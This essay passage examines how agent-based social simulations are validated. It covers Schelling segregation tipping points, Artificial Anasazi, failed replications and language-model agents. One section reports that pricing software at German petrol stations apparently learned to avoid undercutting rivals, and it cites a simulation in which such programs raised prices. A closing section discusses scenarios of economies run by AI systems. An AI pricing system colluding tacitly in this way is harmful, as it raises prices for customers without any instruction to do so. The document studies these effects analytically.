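A search like this can find a break in pure noise, because it picks the place where the data happen to fall most sharply. Card and colleagues avoided this by using a random two-thirds of the tracts to locate the tipping points and only the remaining third to measure what happened there.

| Decade | Average tipping point (minority share) | Drop in white population growth at the tipping point | Drop in rents | Drop in house values |
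|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 11.9% | 12 points | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| 1980s | 13.5% | 14 points | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 1990s | 14.5% | 7 points | 0.6% | 2.2% |

Most cities had tipping points at a minority share between 5% and 20%. Chicago's in the 1970s was about 5%. A few cities showed no clear break, such as Pittsburgh in the 1980s, where white population growth changed smoothly with the minority share. The drops in rents were too small to distinguish from chance, as was the drop in house values in the 1980s. This fits the theory of Card and colleagues, which, unlike Schelling's models, includes prices and allows a neighbourhood to tip without a jump in rents.

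Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, used the same census database and concluded that Schelling's model largely fails. In his version, each white person has a minimum share of white neighbours that they will accept. If F(w) is the proportion of white people whose minimum is w or less, a neighbourhood whose white share is w moves towards F(w), so the change is

Δw = F(w) − w.

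Suppose that the minimum white share white residents will accept follows a bell curve with an average of 75% and a standard deviation of ten points. The tipping point is then a white share of 86%. If whites make up 90% of a neighbourhood, their share rises to 93%, then 97%, and settles at about 99%. If they make up 80%, it falls to 69%, then 28%, then practically zero. The neighbourhood ends up almost entirely white or almost entirely nonwhite, even though the typical white resident would have been content with one that was a quarter nonwhite.

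The model therefore predicts that very white neighbourhoods stay white while mixed ones lose their white residents. Easterly found more white flight from neighbourhoods that were initially very white than from mixed ones. He argues that Card and colleagues tested only whether neighbourhoods are unstable near a particular point, and that finding this instability, which the model requires, is not enough to confirm the model.

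Both results may be right, because Easterly studied the white share of the population, while Card and colleagues mainly studied the number of white residents. A tract can gain white residents and still become less white if its minority population grows faster, and minority populations grew faster than white ones in most American cities. Easterly also first assumed the same tipping point everywhere, then let it vary with neighbourhood characteristics, whereas Card and colleagues estimated one for each city. If cities tip at different points between 5% and 20%, a smooth curve fitted to all of them would blur their separate breaks. The local evidence for thresholds therefore seems sound, but it does not show that tipping explains most of the change in American neighbourhoods.

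### Other causes of a segregated map

Even a map of a highly segregated city cannot confirm Schelling's mechanism. If landlords turn away black tenants, or banks refuse mortgages in black areas, people can end up in separate neighbourhoods without caring who lives next door. Income differences have a similar effect when one group cannot afford homes in half the city, and distance to work also influences where people live. These causes can operate together, and the map shows only their combined result.

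A simulation that resembles a real city does not show what caused the city's segregation. *The Schelling Model of Ethnic Residential Dynamics* (Hatna and Benenson, 2012) compares simulated patterns with where Arabs and Jews lived in the Israeli cities of Yaffo and Ramle. Both cities have mixed areas and areas where nearly everyone belongs to one group. Schelling's standard model usually makes a city either mixed or segregated throughout, but it can produce both kinds of area when the groups differ in size or tolerance. A model of housing policy or prices might produce similar patterns, so the resemblance shows only that preferences could have caused them. *Understanding the Social Context of the Schelling Segregation Model* (Clark and Fossett, 2008) uses surveys to argue that preferences like those people report would help keep groups apart even without discrimination. This does not tell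 us how much of today's segregation those preferences caused.

A sudden change at a threshold is better evidence, because a steady income gap would not explain why white population growth drops abruptly at a minority share of 12%. Card and colleagues also tested some rival explanations. If white families were only moving to less crowded suburbs, the drops should be concentrated in central cities, but they were about as common outside them. If an existing minority district were expanding outwards, tracts near it should tip first, but in the 1970s and 1980s the drops were largest in tracts with no neighbours that had already tipped.

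They then compared tipping points with white residents' racial attitudes in 81 cities. They measured attitudes with survey questions on topics such as interracial marriage and whether owners should be free to refuse to sell to black buyers. After adjusting for other differences between cities, they estimated that the tipping point would be about 7.5 percentage points higher in San Diego, where whites were relatively tolerant, than in Memphis, where they were not. This supports an explanation based on preferences, but cities with more hostile residents may also have had more hostile landlords, lenders and estate agents, and the comparison cannot separate their influence from that of residents. An estate agent who started steering white buyers elsewhere once an area passed a certain minority share would also create a sudden break.

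Builders seem to have contributed too. In the 1990s, in tracts with almost no open land, white population growth dropped by 4.7 points at the tipping point and minority growth rose by the same amount, as the theory predicts when the number of homes is fixed. In tracts with room for new housing, white growth also dropped, but minority growth made up for less than half of the loss. New construction fell sharply in tracts that had tipped, perhaps because builders feared that homes there would lose value. In such places, part of what looks like white flight is white families not moving in because fewer homes were built. Schelling's models have no builders, so they cannot produce this result.

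*Beyond Racial Attitudes* (Blair, 2023) estimates a tipping point for each of 38,000 tracts and emphasises white households' alternatives as well as their attitudes. A household with an attractive place to go may leave at a minority share that another with the same attitudes but fewer choices would accept. In the substitution test's terms, tipping points then depend on the structure of the housing market as well as on residents' decision rules.

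### Petrol stations that let software set prices

Calvano and colleagues' programs learned to keep prices high in a simulated market. German petrol stations, which must report their price changes to a public authority, provide a field test in which researchers can follow individual prices in detail. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, and Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

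Assad and colleagues had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from pricing behaviour. A program can change prices more often than a manager, in smaller steps, and react to rivals more quickly. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these three measures changed abruptly at about the same time. Many of these changes came around the time the software became widely available.

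Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that do not. For example, a manager who expects a profitable year may be more willing to pay for it. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt, because a decision at headquarters affects many stations and is less likely to reflect conditions at any one of them.

Adoption raised margins by 9% on average for stations with local competitors, but not for stations without any. Where there were only two stations, margins did not rise if one adopted, but rose by 28% if both did, which would be a little over 2 cents on a margin of 8 cents a litre. Margins started to rise only about a year after adoption, which suggested to Assad and colleagues that the programs had learned not to undercut each other.

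If the software simply judged demand better than managers do, a station with no rival should also have gained. The pattern fits better if the programs discourage undercutting, since a lone program gains little from doing so while its human rival keeps cutting prices. The evidence is still indirect. Some stations may have changed their pricing habits without buying software, and Assad and colleagues could not inspect the programs. They also could not force one station to cut its price and watch the other's response, as Calvano and colleagues had done. The programs might have raised prices by punishing undercutting or by failing to learn that undercutting pays.

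The two-station markets come close to the graded version of the substitution test. The location, customers and number of competitors stay roughly the same while software replaces neither manager, one or both. The macro-outcome changes only when software replaces both, so the price depends on who sets it. A station that adopted alone gained no higher margin, which suggests that higher margins would not have pushed reluctant rivals to adopt in the way Critch's Production Web describes. A station might still adopt to save staff time, which fuel margins do not capture.

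### Agreement and conflict with the simulations

The petrol station results are consistent with the main finding of Calvano and colleagues' simulation, that rival programs can raise prices without any instruction to do so. The delay also fits, because the simulated programs needed a long time to learn. But the effect sizes are not comparable. The simulated profit gain of 85% measures how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level, while the 28% is an increase over what the stations had earned before.

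Cities have tipping points, as in Schelling's model, but their neighbourhoods change much less completely than the area in his worked example, which ends up with only one group. Tracts that were 20% to 40% minority in 1970 were mostly above their city's tipping point, yet their white population grew slightly during the 1970s, by an amount equal to 0.7% of their initial population. In the 1980s, the white population of tracts in this range grew by 6.6%, and in the 1990s it fell by 3.5%. These neighbourhoods became less white mainly because their minority population grew quickly, not because white residents left en masse within a decade. Some neighbourhoods did change drastically over a longer period. Easterly counted 3,965 tracts, nearly 10% of the 41,321 with data for both years, whose white share fell by at least 50 percentage points between 1970 and 2000.

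The direction of change also differs from Schelling's example, where white residents can drive out black ones or the reverse. In a separate paper, Card, Mas and Rothstein found that American neighbourhoods tip only one way. Neighbourhoods below the threshold attracted both white and minority residents, so a mixed neighbourhood could last as long as it stayed below the threshold.

Tolerance seems to have had a smaller effect in cities than in Schelling's formulas, where raising the tolerance limits enough makes a stable mixture possible. In 1966, 73% of white respondents told Gallup that they would move if black people came to their neighbourhood in "great numbers", and by 1997 only 25% said so. Yet the average tipping point that Card and colleagues found rose only from 11.9% in the 1970s to 14.5% in the 1990s. White respondents may have overstated their tolerance, or other forces, such as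 the alternatives that Blair studies, may have kept tipping points low. The simulations cannot be used to test these explanations against each other, because their residents always act on the preferences the modeller gives them.

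## Why social scientists doubt the validation of agent-based models

An agent-based model can reproduce the way real neighbourhoods tip and still be wrong about why they tip. Social scientists have raised doubts of this kind for decades. As early as 1967, Naylor and Finger called unvalidated simulation models "void of meaning". Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, recount that agent-based modelling spread quickly in the 1990s and early 2000s and stalled from about 2010, as researchers turned to newly available large digital data sets. Critics said that the agents were too simple to stand for people, and that modellers chose rules because they seemed sensible, without evidence that anyone followed them.

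Verification, calibration and validation are easy to confuse. Verifying a model means checking that the program matches its description, calibrating it means setting its parameters so that its output fits data, and validating it means checking that it represents the real system well enough for its intended use. Artificial Anasazi, one of the best-known models in the field, needed all three, and it is a good example of a model that fits history closely while its agents contribute little to the fit.

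### Artificial Anasazi

The model simulates maize farmers in Long House Valley, Arizona, from AD 800 to 1350. The real farmers were ancestors of today's Pueblo peoples and abandoned the valley around 1300. The model's builders, among them the archaeologist Jeffrey Dean and the modellers Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell, used reconstructions of past climate to estimate how much maize the valley could grow each year, and archaeological remains to estimate how many households lived there.

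Each simulated household has five members and needs 800 kg of maize a year. Apart from some random variation, a plot's harvest is

y × q × H,

where y is the yield for that kind of land in that year's weather, q is the quality of the plot's soil, and H is a "harvest adjustment" that scales every harvest in the valley up or down. In the northern and middle parts of the valley, y is 617 kg in a severe drought, 821 kg in a normal year and 1,153 kg in a very wet one. A household that expects too little food looks for another plot, settles within 1,600 metres of it, and leaves the valley if it finds none. Once a household is 16 years old, it has some chance each year of producing a new one.

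Janssen (2009) rebuilt the model in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*. The first difficulty was verification. The published description has households using up their stored maize month by month, but the original program worked in whole years, and Janssen followed the program. A user of the rebuilt version later reported another problem in an online discussion of *Artificial Anasazi 1.1.0*. By default, the model joins the opposite edges of the map, which affects how households search for land. The user had reproduced Janssen's results with that setting, so reproducing them was not enough to expose the problem.

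With calibrated settings, the simulated population rose and fell much as the archaeological estimates did, and the model's builders thought the differences between households were crucial to the match. Diamond (2002) welcomed the combination of data and computer modelling as "a fresh way forward" in *Life with the artificial Anasazi*.

Janssen compared the model with the valley's carrying capacity, which is the number of plots that can each feed one household. This measure involves no households, yet it matched the archaeological record nearly as well as the model did. Adding the households' behaviour improved the fit only modestly. The settings that *Understanding Artificial Anasazi* reports for the best fits support the same conclusion. Where the table gives two values, they come from two ways of measuring the error. In the original builders' version, ages vary between households within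 the range shown.

| Setting | Default | Original builders' best fit | Janssen's best fit | Best fit of the carrying capacity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest adjustment (H) | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.54 or 0.56 |
| Harvest variance | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Age at which a household ends | 30 | 30–36 or 25–38 | 38 | None |
| Last age at which it can split | 30 | 30–32 or 30–38 | 34 | None |
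| Yearly chance of splitting | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.155 | None |

The best-fit values of the two harvest settings are almost the same in every column, whether or not the model includes households, but the values for the settings that govern households' lives depend on who did the fitting and how they measured the error.

With the default harvest settings, a plot in the middle of the valley feeds a household in a normal year if its soil quality q is at least 800/821, or 0.97. If quality varies around 1 with a standard deviation equal to the harvest variance, about 60% of plots meet that threshold. With Janssen's settings, q has to be at least 800/(821 × 0.56), or 1.74, and only about 3% of plots qualify. If the variance had stayed at 0.1, practically none would. Together, the two settings determine how many households the valley can feed, and calibration adjusted that number to fit the archaeological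 estimates.

The households' own settings probably matter less because the population quickly grows to the number the land can feed, and from then on its size mostly follows the weather. With a one-in-eight chance of splitting each year between the ages of 16 and 30, a household produces nearly two new ones in its lifetime. Janssen's best-fit values raise this to nearly three.

Janssen in effect ran an extreme substitution test by removing the agents, and the population curve hardly changed. This suggests that the land and the climate are enough to predict the population fairly well. But the fit is weak evidence that the simulated households behaved like real ones, because many other kinds of household would have produced much the same curve. CoMSES, an online library of computational models, holds later models of the same valley with realistic birth and death rates for each age, one of which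 lets people migrate to and from nearby Black Mesa. These models describe the people better, but matching the total population can't confirm them if the land mostly determines that total.

### Many settings and one history

Economists had made the general version of this criticism two years before Janssen. In *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta (2007) pointed out that such models usually have many parameters, that quite different parameter settings can produce the same output, and that modellers had no agreed way of choosing between those settings. A simulation can also produce thousands of possible histories, but there is only one real history to compare them with. If it differs from most of the simulated histories, the model may be wrong, or the real history may have been an unlikely one.

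Searching a model's settings thoroughly takes many runs. Janssen varied five parameters and averaged 15 runs for each combination. Trying ten values of each parameter would take 100,000 combinations and 1.5 million runs, and each further parameter would multiply both numbers by ten. Larooij and Törnberg quote John von Neumann's remark that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with five, meaning that a model with enough adjustable parameters can be made to fit almost anything.

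Fagiolo and colleagues returned to the problem in a 2019 review of validation in economics and finance. By then, modellers had better tools, such as the surrogate, a quick statistical approximation of a slow simulation. A researcher fits the surrogate to a few thousand runs and then uses it to search millions of settings. This makes calibration faster and more systematic, but it does not help when two settings fit the data equally well, as with the ages in Long House Valley.

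Ecologists have a more direct answer, which Volker Grimm and colleagues named pattern-oriented modelling. One model must reproduce several patterns at different scales, since a wrong mechanism may match one by luck but will rarely match them all. A model of European beech forests was built to reproduce the mosaic of patches and layers in natural forest, and it also matched the age structure of the canopy and the spacing of very old trees, which its builders had not used to develop it. For Long House Valley, a modeller could similarly fit the population total and then check where the simulated households settled and how large their settlements were. This works only if the extra patterns depend on the agents' behaviour. If good land also determines where people settle, a map of settlements adds less evidence than it seems to.

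### Programs that nobody else has run

Heath, Hill and Ciarallo (2009) examined 279 articles for *A Survey of Agent-Based Modeling Practices* and found that about 65% of the models were incompletely validated. Even modellers who did some validation rarely used statistical tests. The survey covers 1998 to mid-2008, when the field was young.

Researchers also could not always reproduce each other's results. In *Replication, Replication and Replication*, Edmonds and Hales (2003) rewrote a model by Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod that had appeared in *Nature* two years earlier. In that model, each agent has a tag, which is a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. An agent gives up a little of its score to help another if their tags differ by no more than its tolerance, and agents with higher scores leave more offspring. Riolo and colleagues found that agents evolved to help each other often, even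 though none returned favours.

Edmonds and Hales each wrote their own program. The results differed at first because the article did not fully specify how to handle ties between agents with equal earnings. Once their programs matched, they could test the original result and found that it depended on a detail. Offspring inherit their parent's tag, so many agents have identical tags, and a difference of zero never exceeds anyone's tolerance. Even an agent with zero tolerance therefore has to help agents with the same tag. When Edmonds and Hales required the difference to be strictly smaller than the tolerance, the helping collapsed. No agent in the original population could refuse to help its relatives. In the substitution test's terms, the class of decision rules omitted the one most likely to change the outcome.

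In 2002, Macy and Sato used a model to warn that too much social mobility could destroy trust between strangers in the United States. Will and Hegselmann programmed the model from its published description and could not reproduce the main effects, as they reported in *A Replication That Failed* (2008). Macy and Sato replied in the same journal, and in 2009 Will published a paper that set out to resolve the discrepancy.

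Larooij and Törnberg describe a "replication crisis" in which researchers could almost never replicate models and traced some findings to software bugs. One such bug is the error in Bruch and Mare's segregation program.

Grimm and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2006, the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts and Details). It sets a fixed order for describing a model: its purpose, the agents and their properties, what happens at each step and in what order, the general ideas behind the design, the starting conditions, the input data, and every submodel with its equations. Readers then know where to find details such as how ties are broken. The protocol has become common in ecology and some of the social sciences, and it would probably have prevented the confusion over ties. But it helps with verification much more than with validation, because even a perfect description of a model gives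 no reason to think that the model resembles the world.

### Possible and actual explanations

Joshua Epstein, who helped to build Artificial Anasazi, had a stricter idea of explanation than most social scientists. His motto was that if you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it. To explain segregation or a population crash, he thought, a researcher has to specify individuals and rules that produce it. A regression that relates segregation to income, however accurate, leaves out how people's choices add up to the result. Epstein considered growing a pattern necessary but not sufficient to explain it, because different rules may produce the same pattern. Modellers have often treated it as sufficient.

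Till Grüne-Yanoff criticized this habit in *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies* (2009), using Artificial Anasazi as his main example. He argued that the model did not establish what caused the population to rise and fall, because nobody could observe the farmers' decision rules or validate them independently. He thought a simulation could still show how a society might work, by breaking its behaviour down into parts that would jointly produce it, but he distinguished this from giving even a possible causal history. Janssen's result from the same year illustrates the point, since the fitted curve does not depend on most of the proposed mechanism.

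The economist Robert Sugden defended such models in *Credible Worlds* (2000), which uses Schelling's checkerboard as one of its two main examples. Sugden described the checkerboard as an imaginary city that could be real. He doubted that it was a simplified picture of any real city, or that Schelling had isolated one cause and held others constant. A reader who finds the imaginary city credible, and sees that mild preferences segregate it, has some reason to think the same process operates in actual cities, much as someone who has studied several real cities might draw a conclusion about another. The inference is inductive, so it can fail.

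This describes well how people use Schelling's model and explains why its variants are persuasive, since each is one more credible city. But credibility depends on what the reader already believes. Larooij and Törnberg report that many social scientists find the checkerboard misleading, because it makes segregation look like a natural product of individual dislikes and leaves out discrimination. Readers disagree in the same way about the Production Web, which Critch found credible and Christiano and Shulman did not. Sugden's standard can't settle a dispute about whether the imaginary world is credible.

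### Forecasts of things that had not happened yet

Forecasting is a harder test of a model than fitting known data, because the modeller cannot adjust the settings to match an outcome that nobody knows. Agent-based modellers had long been unable to match standard economic forecasting methods. In *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) represented the Austrian economy with agents for its households, firms, banks and government bodies, whose properties they took from national accounts, census data and tables of what each industry buys from the others. They compared the model's forecasts of growth and other quantities with those of two standard kinds of model, one that extrapolates statistical relationships between past values and one that derives behaviour from households and firms that plan ahead. They concluded that theirs was the first agent-based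 model able to compete with such methods on data not used to fit it.

Competing with a statistical method that needs only a few equations is a modest achievement for a model with millions of agents. It matters mainly because the agents' detailed rules could have made the forecasts much worse, and did not. It gives little support to any particular rule, since a forecast of total output may be good because the accounts that feed the model are accurate, much as the land drove the population curve in Long House Valley.

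Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2022) modelled Britain's first Covid-19 lockdown, which had no recent precedent, in *Forecasting the Propagation of Pandemic Shocks with a Dynamic Input-Output Model*. The model's units are whole industries. Each industry needs supplies from others, holds stocks, and slows down when workers have to stay at home, customers disappear or an essential input runs out. The researchers asked industry analysts which inputs each industry could do without for a while. Soon after the lockdown began, the researchers forecast how far the economy would shrink.

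| Forecast | Fall in UK output, last quarter of 2019 to second quarter of 2020 | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pichler and colleagues | 21.5% | 0.6 |
| Median of institutions and financial firms | 16.6% | 5.5 |
| Bank of England | 30% | 7.9 |
| What happened | 22.1% | |

This is one forecast of one number, so its accuracy could be partly luck. The industries in the model also don't choose or compete as the agents in most agent-based models do. Still, it suggests how to forecast something unprecedented. The lockdown was new, but the researchers could measure the existing links between industries and use them to work out where the shock would spread.

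### Language models and the old problems

Modellers hoped that language models would answer the complaint that their agents were too simple, because generative agents can remember, argue and explain themselves. Larooij and Törnberg examined whether language models had also given agent-based models better empirical support. They found 209 papers in a database search in March 2025, added others from the reference lists, and kept 35 that simulated several interacting language-model agents and aimed to reproduce human social behaviour.

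Fifteen of the 35 studies relied entirely on subjective assessments, such as whether the agents seemed believable or the results resembled a familiar social pattern, and 22 relied mainly on them. The judges were sometimes the researchers themselves, paid online workers, or another language model. Larooij and Törnberg consider it circular to use a language model as the judge, and they see findings that language models judge as well as people as a warning about untrained human judges. However, roughly half of the studies included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which older agent-based models often lacked. Only one person classified the papers, and many were preprints that may have improved since.

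Even the objective comparisons often tested something other than what the model was built to study. Several studies simulated social media to learn how a platform's design affects its users, but then checked whether the agents' posts read like real ones. Such a study would need to check when users share a post, whom they follow, and how they react to what the platform shows them. When researchers compared behaviour, they sometimes found clear differences. In one simulation of Reddit, an early like or dislike swayed later reactions more strongly among the agents than among people.

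Most of the studies reported a single run, although a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Larooij and Törnberg link this to cost. If 100 agents each interact ten times in each of 100 steps, the simulation makes 100,000 requests to the language model. With 100 tokens (word fragments) in and 100 out per request, one run cost about $5 with the cheapest OpenAI model in June 2025 and about $100 with a more capable one. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two parameters, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs. They estimate that this would cost half a million dollars with the more capable model. Their figures actually give $100,000, which is still far more than it costs to rerun an ordinary agent-based model.

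Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models may make validation harder, for several reasons. Nobody can trace why a language model gave a particular answer. Language models often turn a described person into a stereotype, and they write more politely and at greater length than people do. Their training data also includes the research literature, so if simulated users form an echo chamber, the interaction may have produced it, or the model may be reproducing what has been written about echo chambers. Finally, the answers become more erratic in situations unlike anything in the training data. Larooij and Törnberg single out simulations of scenarios with little or no historical precedent as especially vulnerable.

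The preprint of *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) gave reasons to believe that language models "will" worsen these problems, while the published abstract says only that they "may". The softer version seems right, because some of the problems come from researchers' habits, and researchers can run a simulation more than once and compare it with suitable data. The opacity of language models is harder to fix. A simple model such as Schelling's is useful because it is easy to understand, and a detailed one is useful because it matches data. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that most generative models so far are neither easy to understand nor well matched to data.

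### Replies to the review

Researchers who cite the review have mostly accepted its diagnosis. *GABM Validity* says current checks are often ad hoc and largely unrelated to a simulation's final outcome, and *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) adds the concern that language-model agents behave too much alike. In *Invasion of the Mind Snatchers* (2025), Verhagen, Wijermans and colleagues, who come from the older simulation community, discuss both their worries and productive uses of language models. Ye and colleagues' audit, which found a large effect from the layout of a persona, also responds to this weakness.

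Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026), in *Too human to model*, argue that the trouble would remain even if language models had no technical faults. Their example is a model of how a new product spreads, which Frank Bass published in 1969. If F is the share of people who already have the product, the share who adopt it in a year is

(p + qF)(1 − F),

where p is the influence of advertising and q the influence of other adopters. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.15, half the population has adopted after about 18 years. Doubling p shortens this to about 13 years and doubling q to about 11. Anyone can see what each number does.

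Zeng and colleagues then imagine rebuilding the model with 100 consumers who talk to each other, including a technology enthusiast and a cautious traditionalist. One step of Bass's model is a year, but a conversation lasts a few minutes, so the modeller has to let one conversation represent a year of changing opinions or simulate an enormous number of them. Most of what the consumers say will have nothing to do with the product unless the modeller keeps them on the subject, which makes the conversation scripted. The modeller could tell them to buy once enough of their friends have, but a simple rule would do the same job without any conversation. Zeng and colleagues conclude that such agents fall into an "uncanny valley", more realistic than agents that follow simple rules but still recognisably unlike people.

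This is a thought experiment, not a test, and conversation is incidental to its question. The objection is weaker when researchers study the language itself, such as how one AI system persuades another to accept a bargain.

Tang and Törnberg (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Agents*, propose using language models to help write the simulation but not to take part in it. The language model suggests which variables matter and writes explicit decision rules, which the researcher can inspect, change or reject before an ordinary program runs them. They tried this on Schelling's model, with 300 residents on a board of 400 squares. Segregation was highest when residents' preference for their own group was between 0.5 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowest when it was below 0.1 or above 0.7.

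The decline at the top resembles what Boke and colleagues found for residents who move to any vacancy, since Tang and Törnberg's residents also move to random empty squares. But the language model did not quite reproduce Schelling's rule, in which residents ignore empty squares when they judge a neighbourhood. Its residents stay if a weighted average of the share of like neighbours and the share of empty squares nearby is high enough, so someone with hardly any neighbours of either group could be content. Tang and Törnberg say that the addition leaves the core mechanism unchanged, though it makes the decision rule different. The advantage of their approach is that a researcher can see the addition and remove it. Tang and Törnberg also concede that the language model's training data probably included descriptions of Schelling's model, so the test cannot show that the language model would produce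 good rules for an unfamiliar problem.

In *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) see this development as the latest revival of the old hope of finding universal laws of society, which each new computational method has encouraged.

### An economy with no past

Both Critch and Kulveit et al. make claims about an economy in which AI systems do most of the work and make most of the decisions. No such economy has existed, so nobody can calibrate a model to its history or test a forecast against it. Even 550 years of data from Long House Valley were not enough for modellers to work out how its households behaved.

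Researchers can still validate parts of a model. They can test market rules in the laboratory, study the effects of pricing software in the field, as at the German petrol stations, and measure how much faster a firm grows when it drops a safety check. When the agents are language models standing for AI systems, researchers can observe those systems directly, as they never could with medieval farmers. However, the systems that would run such an economy may behave differently from today's. Pichler and colleagues show that measured parts can be enough to forecast a new situation, but their forecast covered a few months in which the links between industries stayed largely the same, while Critch's story runs for years and replaces those links.

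Early data might also fit several models that predict different final outcomes. In the earlier selection model, fast firms start with 1% of the market and grow by a factor of 1.05 each period, while careful firms grow by a factor of 1.03. In a second version, fast firms could grow by a factor of about 1.061 but lose 1% of their business to careful firms each period because of scandals, strikes or new regulations.

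| Period | Fast firms' share, no opposition | Fast firms' share, with opposition |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 6.5% | 6.3% |
| 200 | 32% | 28% |
| 400 | 96% | 63% |
| Eventually | 100% | 65% |

For the first hundred periods, no realistic measurement of market shares could distinguish the two models, yet one ends with the careful firms gone and the other with them still holding about a third of the market. To choose between the models, a researcher would have to measure the opposition directly, by tracking how much business moves after each scandal or new rule. But people's reactions to the first scandals may be a poor guide to how they will react once they depend on the firms involved.
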